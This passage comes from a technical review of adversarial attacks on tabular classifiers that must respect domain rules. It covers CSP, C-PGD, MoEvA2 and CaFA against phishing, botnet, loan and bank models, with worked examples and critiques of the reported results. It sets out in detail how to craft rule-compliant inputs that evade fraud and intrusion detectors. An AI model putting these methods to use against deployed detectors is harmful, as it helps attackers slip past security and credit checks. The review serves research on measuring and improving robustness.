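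Datasets this small don't require a solver. When each literal names one value, there are as many candidate clauses as possible combinations of values and bins, which is about 8,400 for the phishing pages. Checking them all against the 1,995 learned rules takes about 17 million clause checks. At the speed of the researchers' own learning program, this would take under two seconds and would be needed only once. An attack could then test the compliant combinations on the model and choose one that it misclassifies. It would still have to try several values within each bin, since the model's classification can vary there.

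### Changing one feature at a time

PGD can alter all ten features of a phishing page, so a repair that frees two may have to satisfy the constraints with the other eight still altered. Sheatsley and colleagues suspected that this was why so many repairs failed, so they designed the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), an attack that changes fewer features.

Like JSMA, CSP chooses features by their saliency. Let aᵢ be the gradient of the target class's score with respect to feature i, and let bᵢ be the sum of the gradients for all the other classes. The saliency of the feature is

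Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ and bᵢ have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise.

CSP picks the feature whose saliency is furthest from zero and moves it one small step in the direction of the saliency's sign. For three features with a = (0.3, −0.5, 0.4) and b = (−0.2, 0.6, 0.1), the saliencies are 0.06, −0.30 and 0, so CSP lowers the second feature. The third saliency is 0 because raising that feature would also raise the other classes' scores. If the attacker wants any error rather than a specific target class, CSP uses the correct class and reverses the signs of the gradients.

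CSP can choose the same feature many times, so even a long attack may alter only a few features. This leaves less to repair and makes a repair more likely to exist. Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules from the full datasets, including the test records, so every original record complies with them. If CSP has changed two features and the program frees those two, DPLL can always restore their original values. If PGD has changed all ten, freeing two cannot restore the original record, so DPLL needs a different compliant record that contains the eight fixed values, and one may not exist.

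A high repair rate for CSP is therefore partly a consequence of the method's design. It doesn't show that the attacks still work after repair, because restoring the original input also counts as a successful repair.

### Results on network flows and phishing pages

Sheatsley and colleagues attacked small neural networks. The network for the phishing pages had one hidden layer of 20 units, and the one for NSL-KDD had two, of 60 and 32 units. The attacker had full access to the models. Each step changed a continuous feature by 0.01, so 35 steps could move it by up to about a third of its range. A categorical feature could change category in a single step.

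On both datasets, at least 60% of PGD's results violated the rules after more than 10 steps, and the share peaked at 82%. At most 10% of CSP's results violated them after 10 steps. DPLL could not repair about 40% of PGD's results on the phishing pages, but it repaired nearly all of CSP's.

The researchers then compared the models' accuracy under attack with and without the rules. Enforcing the rules made the largest difference for PGD on the phishing pages, where accuracy rose by 34 percentage points. When PGD took only a few steps, DPLL could repair most of its outputs, but the model classified many of the repaired records correctly.

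On NSL-KDD, running PGD for longer produced more results that DPLL could not repair, and the measured accuracy went up. This doesn't show that the model resisted a stronger attack, because an attacker who found a compliant record that fooled the model after 10 steps would keep it regardless of the next 25. A fairer measure would count an attack as successful if repair produced such a record after any number of steps.

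### Unrepaired records in the accuracy figures

These figures are robust accuracies, so they count a record as correctly classified both when the model was right and when the repair found no input to submit to it.

Ben-Tov and colleagues restate the phishing results so that the two can be separated. The last two rows below follow from the others.

| Share of altered phishing pages | PGD | CSP |
|---|---|---|
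| Complied before repair | 25% | 80% |
| Complied after repair | 60% | 100% |
| Complied after repair and fooled the model | 60% | 60% |
| Complied after repair, but the model was right | 0% | 40% |
| Still violated the rules, counted as correct | 40% | 0% |

The accuracy is 40% for both attacks, but for different reasons. Every PGD result that complied after repair fooled the model, so the whole 40% comes from unrepaired records, which more than accounts for the 34 points of regained accuracy. Accuracy would have been 20% if other repairs could have made half of these records compliant without losing the misclassification, and zero if they could have done so for all of them.

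For CSP, the model classified 40% of the compliant results correctly. But 80% of the results complied before the repair, which changed only the other 20%. At least half of the correctly classified results were therefore ones that the repair had not changed, so the attack itself had failed on them.

A failed repair is also weak evidence that no suitable record exists. DPLL proves only that no values of the two freed features satisfy the rules while the other eight keep their altered values. Freeing a third feature, or a different pair, might have worked.

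The balance between the two kinds of failure depends on the implementation. Sheatsley and colleagues' code was not public, so Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote their own version of the PGD attack and its repair. On the phishing pages, 89.4% of its results complied after repair, but only 32.4% both complied and fooled the model. The more common failure, at 57%, was a record that complied but did not fool the model, either because the repair undid the attack or because the attack had never worked. The program could not repair the other 10.6%.

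Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD, then used a mathematical programming solver to look for a compliant vector close to PGD's result and within the distance limit. The solver either found no solution or returned a vector that no longer fooled the classifier. They concluded that the attack itself had to take the rules into account.

### Repairing at every step

In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues tried keeping the record compliant with the rules after every step of the attack. This sometimes trapped the search in a small region around the original record. They compare the compliant records in constrained domains to "archipelagos", and the input space of an unconstrained domain to a supercontinent.

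Small steps can cause this. Suppose a feature's permitted values lie from 0.25 to 0.50 and from 0.75 to 1. An attack starts at 0.45 and raises the value by 0.01 at a time. After a few steps the value enters the gap between the ranges, and the repair moves it back to 0.50, the nearest permitted value. Each later step enters the gap again, and the repair undoes it. An attack that ignored the rules until the end would cross the gap in about 25 steps.

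Categories can form islands too. If the only valid records were TCP with SSH and UDP with NTP, changing either feature alone would break a rule, and the repair could only change it back, so the attack would have to change both at once. In the earlier example, DNS connects the two because a flow can switch from SSH to DNS, then from TCP to UDP, and then from DNS to NTP. But an attack that accepts only steps that lower the detector's score may be unable to take this route.

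These traps limit the attack's search but not a real attacker, who submits only the final record and so doesn't need the intermediate records to be possible. The 2020 attack by Sheatsley and colleagues also enforced rules after every change, but it could move between islands because it switched the protocol and cleared the incompatible features in one step.

### The argument that rules protect models

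Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constrained domains are "inherently more robust against adversarial examples". A strong argument for this is that adding a rule to a fixed model can remove adversarial examples but cannot create them. They used the most permissive rules their method could learn, gave the attacker full access to the models, and added no defence, yet accuracy rose by up to 34 points. Stricter rules would exclude more attacks, and training the model to resist attacks might protect it further. On this view, tests that ignore the rules overstate the danger, sometimes by a lot.

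The logical part of this argument is sound, but it doesn't determine how much protection the rules give. The rules might remove most adversarial examples and still leave one near almost every record. Measuring the protection requires an attack that searches well among compliant records. The attacks here applied the rules only at the end, in a repair step that didn't use the model. The 34 points are therefore better evidence that the rules are effective against this combination of attack and repair than that they make the model robust.

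The protection was limited even by this measure. The phishing model's accuracy still fell from more than 94% on unaltered pages to about 40% under attack with the rules enforced. The conclusion also conflicts with the group's 2020 study, although that study used different rules and models. Ben-Tov and colleagues later challenged the 2021 conclusion with an attack that succeeded more often on the same phishing data under rules learned in the same way.

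## Penalties and evolutionary search, 2022

Simonetto and colleagues, who published the final version of their framework for constrained attacks in 2022, tried unsuccessfully to repair PGD's results with Gurobi. They labeled the combination "PGD + SAT", although Gurobi is a commercial mathematical programming solver.

On the botnet data (CTU-13), PGD alone fooled a neural network on all 389 hostile records, but every altered record broke the rules. Gurobi made all of them compliant, but none of the repaired records fooled the network. On the loan data (LCLD), PGD fooled a network on 22.2% of 4,000 applications, and again none of the results were compliant. Gurobi found compliant versions for 2.43% of the applications, and none of these fooled the network.

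The two failures have different causes. On the botnet data, Gurobi returned the wrong compliant vectors. Compliant vectors that fooled this network existed for every record, since another attack in the same study found them. On the loan data, Gurobi usually returned nothing, even though the original application was always a valid answer. The non-linear loan rules may have been too hard for Gurobi, or the researchers may have made the query too narrow.

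Simonetto and colleagues then built two attacks that account for the rules throughout the search. One follows gradients, and the other evolves a population of candidates. Both need a numerical measure of how badly a vector breaks the rules.

### Turning rules into penalties

The analyst first writes the rules in a small formal language:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

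Here ω is a rule and ψ is a numerical expression. Vertical bars separate the permitted forms. The symbols ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or", ⪰ stands for any of the comparisons <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >, and ⊕ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. An expression can contain constants (c), features of the altered vector (f) and values from the original vector (xᵢ).

Rules can use the original values to limit the change itself. For example, "the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections" becomes f ≥ xᵢ. If-then rules are written with "or", so the rule about "http" and slashes in web addresses becomes "http ≤ 0 or slash > 0". The language cannot express powers, which the instalment formula needs. Loans in this dataset run for either 36 or 60 months, so an analyst could write one equation for each loan length, using repeated multiplication instead of powers, and join the two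 with "or". The TabularBench software also lets users define their own operators.

A program then translates each rule into a penalty function, which is zero when the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ω₁ and ω₂ | penalty of ω₁ + penalty of ω₂ |
| ω₁ or ω₂ | the smaller of the two penalties |
| ψ ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ} | the smallest abs(ψ − ψᵢ) |
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
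| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ) |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | abs(ψ₁ − ψ₂) |

In the table, abs means the absolute value and τ is a tiny positive number. Swapping the sides turns ≥ and > into ≤ and <, and ≠ can be written as "less than or greater than".

The loan from earlier can serve as an example. An attack has raised the amount to 10,100, at 1% a month over 36 months, and left the instalment at 332.14. Suppose it has also changed the borrower's accounts, so that 12 are open out of a total of 9. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give the rule that this breaks: open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. The penalties are:

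- open accounts ≤ total accounts: max(0, 12 − 9) = 3
- term = 36 or term = 60: min(0, 24) = 0
- instalment = the value from the formula: abs(332.14 − 335.46) = 3.32

The total is 6.32. Closing three accounts and raising the instalment by 3.32 would bring it to zero.

This total adds numbers of accounts to amounts of money, so it depends on the units. If the instalment were in cents, the third penalty would be about 332, far larger than the first. The penalty also depends on how a rule is written. If an address contains "http" once and no slash, the penalty for "http ≤ 0 or slash > 0" is min(1, τ), which is almost zero even though the vector breaks the rule. Replacing "slash > 0" with "slash ≥ 1" gives a penalty of 1.

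### C-PGD

The gradient attack, constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD), subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD tries to raise. One step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( R( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y) − Σ ∇penalty(xₜ, ωᵢ)) ) )

where Π is PGD's usual projection and R is a repair function.

The sum includes only rules with convex penalties. A convex penalty has no separate valleys, so moving downhill always leads towards compliance. Linear inequalities and linear equations have convex penalties, but a rule with an "or" usually does not. The penalty for "term = 36 or term = 60" is zero at both values and rises to 12 at 48 months, halfway between them. A gradient attack that starts at 36 would have to climb over this peak to reach 60.

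C-PGD uses R for the remaining rules, which directly changes features after each step. For a rule of the form f = ψ, the repair described by Simonetto and colleagues in the 2023 study sets f to the value of ψ, much as FENCE recomputes dependent features. It also rounds whole-number features towards their original values, which keeps them within their bounds. For example, a feature that the attack has raised from 4 to 4.6 returns to 4. The repair does not fix inequalities.

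The 2022 formula applies the projection after the repair, so pulling a vector back within the distance limit can break an equation that R has just restored. The group's later formulas apply the repair last, which can push the vector past the limit instead.

### How a penalty can stall the search

Suppose two features, u and w, must be equal. They might be a domain's total number of connections and its average number of connections per address, when all the connections come from one address. The penalty is abs(u − w). The model's loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of u and does not depend on w, and the model is wrong once u reaches 0.50. The attack starts at u = w = 0.20, with a step of 0.04 and no repair.

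1. The penalty is zero, so only the loss has an effect. It moves u to 0.24.
2. Now u is too large. The penalty pulls it down with a strength of 1, which outweighs the loss's upward pull of 0.5, and also pulls w up. The result is u = 0.20 and w = 0.24.
3. Now w is too large. The loss and the penalty both push u up, and the penalty pushes w down. The result is u = 0.24 and w = 0.20, the same point as after step 1.

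The attack repeats the last two steps forever, although u = w = 0.50 obeys the rule and fools the model. If the loss pulled with a strength of 2 instead, both features would increase, but u would stay 0.04 above w. The final vector would fool the model but break the rule.

Multiplying the penalty by a weight changes this balance, but the best weight depends on the model, the record and the rule. Steps proportional to the gradient, instead of steps based on its signs, would zigzag and make slow progress. In this case, setting w equal to u after every step solves the problem completely. This kind of repair can do so only when the rule gives one feature as a formula of the others.

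### MoEvA2

The group's earlier evolutionary attack on a bank's overdraft model, CoEvA2, also combined its goals in a weighted sum. Its successor, MoEvA2 (multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack), keeps three goals separate:

- the model's probability for the original class, which must fall below the decision threshold;
- the distance from the original vector, which must not exceed ε;
- the total penalty, which must be zero.

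The search uses only the values of these three functions and not their slopes. It can therefore handle every rule in the language, including those with "or", and attack models that have no gradient. It works as follows:

1. Fill the population with copies of the original vector.
2. Choose parents and cross them. A child takes the features between two random cut points from one parent and the rest from the other.
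3. Mutate the children by randomly changing features that the attacker controls. The mutation respects bounds and other rules on single features.
4. Add the children to the population and compute the three goals for every member.
5. Keep the best members, discard the others and return to step 2.

In preliminary experiments, Simonetto and colleagues found that starting from copies of the original worked better than starting from random vectors, because the original already obeys every rule. They chose this form of crossover because children inherit their parents' values, which helps keep them compliant. Crossover can still break relations between features, however. If one parent has an amount of 10,000 and an instalment of 332.14, and the other has 10,100 and 335.46, a child that takes the amount from one and the instalment from the other violates the formula that links them.

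The selection in step 5 relies on dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three goals and better on at least one. Suppose the model's threshold is 0.5 and the population contains four candidates:

| Candidate | Probability | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the original) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

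C dominates D, but no candidate dominates A, B or C, so these three form the first group to survive. If there is room for more, the algorithm takes candidates from the next group and favours those that add variety.

B is the only candidate that fools the model, but it breaks the rules. A weighted sum that multiplied the penalty by 10 would rank B last. MoEvA2 keeps it alongside C, and a later child may combine B's effect on the model with C's compliance. A population can also explore several compliant regions at once, while C-PGD follows a single path and can get stuck.

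### Results on neural networks

Simonetto and colleagues scaled features from 0 to 1 and limited the ℓ2 distance to 0.2 for loans and 4 for botnets. The largest possible distances are about 6.9 and 27.5. The table gives percentages of the attacked records.

| Data | Attack | Compliant | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 |
| Loans | PGD, then Gurobi | 2.43 | 0 | 0 |
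| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Botnets | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Botnets | PGD, then Gurobi | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Botnets | C-PGD | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| Botnets | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On loan applications, C-PGD fooled the network about as often as PGD did, and most of its results obeyed the rules. But it produced a result that did both for only 9.85% of the applications. If the two outcomes had been independent, the share would have been about 13.6%, so the two goals seem to have conflicted. Doubling the steps to 2,000 raised the success rate only to 10.75%.

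On the botnet data, the penalties eliminated most of C-PGD's misclassifications but produced no compliant vectors. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 rules, whose gradients can point in different or opposite directions. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of rules. The number of rules is also an obstacle in itself. If each rule held for 99% of the vectors, independently of the others, only 2.7% of the vectors would satisfy all 360.

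C-PGD's low scores may partly reflect its implementation. The 2023 study and Simonetto and colleagues' 2024 study both ran it for ten steps, with a distance limit of 0.5, on a type of network called RLN trained on the loan data. It cut the network's accuracy on the attacked class from 68.1% to 1.9% in the 2023 study but left it at 68.3% in the 2024 study. Both studies describe the same schedule for shrinking the steps, so the difference probably comes from the code. With ten steps, this schedule makes each step a tenth as long as the one before, so together they cover only about 11% of the permitted distance.

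MoEvA2's success rates are better evidence of how vulnerable the networks are, because they show that compliant attacks exist. But its 100% in the "compliant" column means little, because the search starts with compliant copies of the original input.

### Random forests

MoEvA2 also attacked random forests on four datasets. Simonetto and colleagues compared it with an older attack on decision trees that ignores the rules.

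| Data | Older attack: both | MoEvA2: compliant | MoEvA2: misclassified | MoEvA2: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0 | 99.98 | 61.84 | 41.51 |
| Botnets | 0 | 100 | 7.62 | 5.41 |
| Malware | 0 | 100 | 100 | 39.30 |
| Web addresses | 8.50 | 100 | 32.06 | 31.89 |

The attack succeeded much less often on the forests than on the neural networks, most clearly on the botnet data, where it succeeded on 5.41% of records instead of 100%. The forests may be more robust, or they may only be harder to search. A forest's output changes in jumps, which means many mutations leave the probability unchanged and give the search no direction. These results don't show which explanation is correct.

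The distance limit also excludes many attacks. For the loan, malware and web address datasets, it was 0.2, which is too small for an attack to add a single imported function to a malware file's list or change a loan's category. The rates for these datasets therefore measure only robustness to small numerical changes. Simonetto and colleagues then tested retraining and added features as defences.

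### The cost in model queries

MoEvA2 queries the model once for each child, so the number of queries per record is the number of generations times the children per generation. The 2023 study used 100 generations of 100 children by default, or 10,000 queries. C-PGD needs one gradient per step and ran for ten steps. MoEvA2 took about 20 to 210 times as long as C-PGD, depending on the dataset and network.

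The number of generations MoEvA2 needs varies with the data. In the 2022 study, it succeeded on 95.45% of loans after 50 generations and 98.45% after 200. On botnets, it succeeded on 12.92% of records after 100 generations, so a test that stopped there would have made the detector look fairly robust. The success rate rose to 99.48% after 500 generations and 100% after 1,000.

The 2023 study repeated this kind of test on other networks, with a limit of 0.5. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for three network designs.

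| Queries per record | Loans, RLN | Botnets, RLN | Botnets, VIME | Botnets, TabTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.7 | 96.4 | 88.8 | 95.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 94.0 | 40.8 | 95.3 |
| 40,000 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 95.3 |

On the loan data, the longest search did worse than the shorter ones, possibly because MoEvA2 returns only its final population. A successful vector from an earlier generation may have disappeared by then. Saving each successful vector when it first appears would prevent this.

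Someone testing their own model can make 40,000 queries for each record if they have the computing time. A real attacker would have to send that many queries to a bank or a network monitor, which might notice. The attacker would also need the model's probabilities, but many systems return only a decision.

The 2022 study presents MoEvA2 as needing no tuning for each new use. Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, says it takes heavy computation and has many settings to tune, and the botnet results support this later view. The group's next attack, CAA, saves time by running a faster gradient attack, CAPGD, before MoEvA2. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) still uses the penalty table and calls MoEvA2 the state of the art among search-based attacks with domain rules.

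### When the search finds nothing

An adversarial example found by MoEvA2 is as conclusive as one found by an exact solver, because anyone can check it by running the model on it, computing its constraint penalties and measuring its distance from the original input. Checking equality constraints requires a tolerance, which the analyst can set in TabularBench's software.

An attack's failure does not prove that a network is robust. In 2024, the TabularBench family of studies could not bring TabTransformer's accuracy on botnet data below 95.3% at a limit of 0.5, even with 1,000 generations. The network may have no compliant adversarial examples within that limit, or MoEvA2 may be unable to find them. On the same data, RLN looked slightly more robust than TabTransformer after 2,500 queries but had almost no robustness left after 40,000.

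An exact solver can settle such cases if a single query contains the model, the rules and the distance limit. The query given to Gurobi after PGD left out the model, so its answers could not show whether a compliant attack existed. The two neural networks in the 2022 study have only 112 and 160 hidden units, fewer than the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that three verifiers handled completely in 2026. But the 2022 networks have far more inputs, and their non-linear rules and whole-number features would make the query harder. An analyst could run MoEvA2 first and give the solver only the records on which it fails.

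## Mined database rules and repair with Z3, 2024

The attacks that Simonetto and colleagues built in 2022 relied on rules that experts had written. CaFA (Cost-aware Feasible Attacks), which Ben-Tov and colleagues presented in 2024, returns to rules learned from data and to repair by a solver. It has three stages:

1. Mine rules from the training data with a tool designed for databases.
2. Alter a record with TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables, until the model errs.
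3. If the altered record breaks the mined rules, repair it with the solver Z3.

The first stage runs once for each dataset, and the other two run for each record.

### Rules about pairs of records

The mined rules are denial constraints, which database researchers use to find errors in tables. A denial constraint is a list of comparisons between two records that cannot all be true at once. Chu, Ilyas and Papotti, in *Discovering Denial Constraints*, give the example that an American citizen cannot have a lower salary and a higher tax rate than another citizen in the same state. For any two records x and x′:

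not (x.state = x′.state and x.salary < x′.salary and x.tax > x′.tax)

An attack alters only one record, so CaFA takes the other one from the training data. Suppose this comparison record is a citizen of Ohio with a salary of 60,000 and a tax rate of 4%. Filling in these values gives a rule about the altered record alone:

state is not Ohio, or salary ≥ 60,000, or tax rate ≤ 4%

This is a clause like those in earlier sections, except that its literals can compare numbers. Z3 accepts such literals, so the values don't need to be binned first.

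Rules of this kind can detect small changes that rules about bins miss. In the earlier loan example, an attack raised the amount from 10,000 to 10,100 and left the instalment at 332.14. The following denial constraint holds for real loans:

not (x.rate = x′.rate and x.term = x′.term and x.amount > x′.amount and x.instalment ≤ x′.instalment)

When the original loan is the comparison record, the altered loan breaks this rule because its amount is larger but its instalment is not. The rule checks only the order of the values, not the formula behind them, so an instalment of 333 would pass even though the correct value is 335.46. A second comparison record, with an amount of 10,050 and an instalment of 333.80, would catch that error too. Using more comparison records brings the rules closer to the formula.

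### Mining with a tolerance

Valiant's algorithm can delete a true rule because of a single faulty record. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid this by using FastADC, a program that keeps rules that have a few exceptions. *Fast Approximate Denial Constraint Discovery* (Xiao, Tan and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a table of two apples, two bananas and a cabbage. One apple is labeled "fruit" and the other, probably by mistake, "vegetable".

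The sensible rule is that two rows with the same food must have the same label. Five rows make 20 ordered pairs, and the two apple rows break the rule in both orders, so the error rate is 2/20, or 10%. A program that allows no exceptions discards this rule and keeps narrower versions that hold only by accident, such as one that applies only when the two rows also match in an unrelated column. With a tolerance of 10%, the program keeps the general rule. Livshits, Heidari and Ilyas (2020), in *Approximate Denial Constraints*, likewise argue that allowing exceptions gives more general and "less contrived" rules.

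FastADC works in two phases. It first notes which comparisons are true for each pair of records and counts how many pairs share each set of true comparisons. A pair breaks a rule when all of the rule's comparisons are true for it, so these counts are enough to calculate any rule's error rate. It then searches for every rule whose error rate is within the tolerance, leaving out any rule that has a shorter version also within the tolerance.

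The first phase takes time proportional to the square of the number of records. The bank marketing data that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested have about 39,000 training records, or about 1.5 billion ordered pairs. The second phase depends on the number of possible comparisons. These data have seven ordered features, which can use six operators (=, ≠, <, >, ≤ and ≥), and four categorical ones, which can use only = and ≠. If a rule contains at most one comparison for each feature, there are 7⁷ · 3⁴, or about 67 million, possible rules. Allowing comparisons between any two ordered features would raise this to about 10⁴³. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore compared each feature only with the same feature in the other record of a pair, so their rules cannot directly express a relation such as "host name length ≤ address length".

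They set the tolerance at 1% and describe it in one place as a limit on the share of training samples that break a rule. But FastADC counts pairs, and the two measures can differ widely. In the food table, 10% of the pairs break the rule, but those pairs involve two of the five rows (40%). With 39,000 records, a rule stays within the tolerance even if every record conflicts with 390 others. The same tolerance lets the program keep a true rule even if almost 200 faulty records each conflict with every other record.

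### Choosing 5,000 rules

Each denial constraint gives one rule for every comparison record. For the bank data, 5,000 constraints and 39,000 training records would make almost 200 million rules, far too many for a solver. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore rank the constraints by four measures:

- how short the constraint is;
- how many of its comparisons are true for typical pairs, which indicates how much support it has in the data;
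- the share of pairs that break it;
- the share of records that break it in at least one pair.

The ranking score is a weighted sum of these measures. The researchers chose the weights by judgement, after inspecting the rankings that different values produced. For each constraint they keep, they choose the comparison records that real records conflict with least often. Their usual set has 5,000 constraints with one comparison record each. In the loan example, one comparison record would not have been enough to catch the instalment of 333.

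### Measuring soundness and completeness

Completeness is fairly easy to estimate: it is the share of unaltered test records that satisfy the rules. Soundness is harder, because it requires records that are known to be impossible. Ben-Tov and colleagues made such records from "golden" constraints, which people had written and which nearly all the data obey. Two members of the team, Deutch and Frost, had already derived four for the bank data:

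- If the bank had not contacted a client in an earlier campaign, the outcome of that campaign is "unknown".
- The outcome is "unknown" only if there was no earlier contact.
- Students are single and at most 35 years old.
- Administrators have a secondary education.

(The second rule, as the paper writes it, also includes the first.)

For each golden constraint, the program takes test records that satisfy the mined rules and randomly changes a value to violate that constraint. For example, it might give a client with no earlier contact the outcome "success". The measured soundness is the share of changed records that violate the mined rules.

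| Rules for the bank data | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm, one value per literal | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 denial constraints, 1 comparison record each | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints, 1 comparison record each | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 7,000 denial constraints, 500 comparison records each | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

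The 51,000 rules from Valiant's algorithm and the set of 100 denial constraints both detect hardly any of the impossible records. The largest set of denial constraints detects all of them but would be useless for testing a model because it also rejects 86% of real records. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set of 5,000 because it had the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of completeness and soundness. This set still rejects 11.7% of real records because the few exceptions to each rule add up across 5,000 rules.

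The 75.1% figure is strong evidence that these rules are better than those from Valiant's algorithm, but weaker evidence that they are good. The four golden constraints cover only three relations, and two of those usually hold in the data but don't have to, since a student can be 36 and an administrator can have a degree. Random changes are also often large, whereas an attack makes small changes and searches for gaps in the rules, so it may get impossible records past them more than a quarter of the time.

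Martin, de Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why False Denial Constraints are Discovered*, tested leading mining algorithms against curated sets of true rules and found that the share of false constraints was rarely below 95%. They attribute this to the standard definition of a valid constraint, and propose a stricter one that accepted only true rules in their experiments. Ben-Tov and colleagues' ranking may remove many of the false rules, but nobody has checked their 5,000 constraints in this way. In *LIMA*, the same database group describes a system that updates mined constraints as the data change, so that an analyst doesn't have to mine them again.

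### TabPGD and fewer changed features

Ordinary PGD moves every feature by the same amount, which makes little sense when one feature is a share between 0 and 1 and another is a count in the thousands. TabPGD scales each step by the feature's range. If Rᵢ is the range of feature i and δᵢ is its change, the limit is

|δᵢ| / Rᵢ ≤ ε for every ordered feature

In most of the experiments, ε was 1/30 and each step was a hundredth of that. A count that ranges from 0 to 3,000 moves by 1 in each step and by at most 100 in total, while a share moves by about 0.0003 in each step and by at most 0.033 in total. The attack rounds values that must be whole numbers and keeps every value within its bounds.

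Categories have no natural step size, so TabPGD adds up the gradient of each category's column over all steps so far and selects the category with the largest total. Suppose the gradients for DNS and NTP are 0.2 and 0.4 in the first step, then 0.3 and 0 in the second. The attack selects NTP after the first step and DNS after the second, when DNS has a total of 0.5 and NTP has 0.4. The limit ε doesn't apply to categories, so the attack can always change the category.

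An optional extension, CWL0, reduces the number of changed features. After each run of TabPGD, it gives every feature the score gᵢ · δᵢ / Rᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient. A low score suggests that changing that feature contributed little to the misclassification. CWL0 freezes the lowest-scoring feature at its original value and runs TabPGD again, repeating this process until the attack fails or reaches 30 rounds.

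As with CSP, an attack that changes fewer features is less likely to break the rules. Against a neural network trained on the phishing data, TabPGD alone produced compliant records 19.4% of the time, while TabPGD with CWL0 did so 49.6% of the time. Neither version had access to the rules. Among successful attacks, adding CWL0 reduced the average number of changed features from 5.5 to 2.1.

### Repair with a binary search

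CaFA's repair uses the ranking of Sheatsley and colleagues, freeing first the features whose current values satisfy the fewest rules. It searches for the smallest number of freed features that allows a repair, up to half of all the features, rather than fixing the number in advance. If a repair exists when the first k features in the ranking are free, one also exists when more are free, because the solver can leave the extra features at their altered values.

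A binary search can use this pattern to find the smallest number of features to free. If freeing 25 features is enough, the smallest number is at most 25; otherwise it is higher. With a maximum of 50, the search takes about six calls to Z3, compared with up to 50 if the program tried each number in turn. The method assumes that Z3 reaches a result on every call. If it times out on a problem that has a solution, the search may free more features than necessary.

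The search finds the shortest prefix of the ranking that allows a repair, which may not be the smallest set of features that would. In the earlier record (TCP, NTP, SYN), the flag ranks before the service, so the search frees both, although freeing the service alone would be enough.

The cap can turn this inefficiency into a failure. Half of three features, rounded down, is one, so a program with this cap would free only the flag and report that no repair exists. With ten features, as in the phishing data, there are only 638 sets of at most five, so a program could try them all.

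The Z3 query also limits how far the freed features can move. But like the DPLL repair, it does not include the model, so the repaired input may no longer be misclassified.

### Results under denial constraints

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the attacks on neural networks with five hidden layers of 128 units each. Besides the phishing and bank data, they used the Adult data, which record whether a person's income is above a threshold. The table shows the feasible success rate, averaged over three runs with 1,000 test records each.

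| Attack, with access to the rules | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then Z3 | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| TabPGD, then Z3 | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then Z3 | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

CaFA did best on all three datasets. It also beat MoEvA2 against TabNet, a network designed for tables, with rates of 44.1%, 17.6% and 43.7%. Part of CaFA's lead over PGD and C-PGD comes from the settings of those two attacks. Both had a limit of 100 for every feature, whatever its range, which hardly restricts a proportion or a yes-or-no feature. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the settings that gave each attack its highest feasible success rate, but only CaFA, their own attack, scaled its steps to the features.

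CWL0 improved compliance before repair but slightly lowered the final success rate, most clearly on the phishing data. Its advantage is that successful attacks changed fewer features, an average of 3.1 instead of 5.5 on phishing pages.

CWL0 also saved time. Z3 accounted for a notable share of CaFA's running time, but a smaller one when the attack had changed fewer features, probably because more records already obeyed the rules. CaFA took about as long per record as PGD and less time than C-PGD or MoEvA2. These times don't include mining the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues warn that running the attack on every batch of training data, as a defence might require, could be too slow.

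### The dispute over whether rules protect models

Sheatsley and colleagues found in 2021 that enforcing learned rules restored up to 34 points of accuracy, and concluded that rules make models more robust. At most 60% of their altered phishing pages both obeyed the rules and fooled the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues learned rules from the phishing data in the same way, with one value per literal, and reached a rate of 87.6%. The rates on the bank and Adult data were 87.8% and 83.2%.

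Most of the improvement seems to come from TabPGD. On the phishing data, 77.7% of its results, with CWL0, obeyed the rules and fooled the model before any repair. PGD with tuned settings reached 3.3% before repair and 67.1% after. The comparison with 2021 isn't exact, because the networks and the binning method were different. The paper's success rate also includes pages that the model got wrong before the attack, about 5% of the total. Neither difference is likely to explain a gap of almost 28 points, so the result is good evidence that the earlier attacks were weak.

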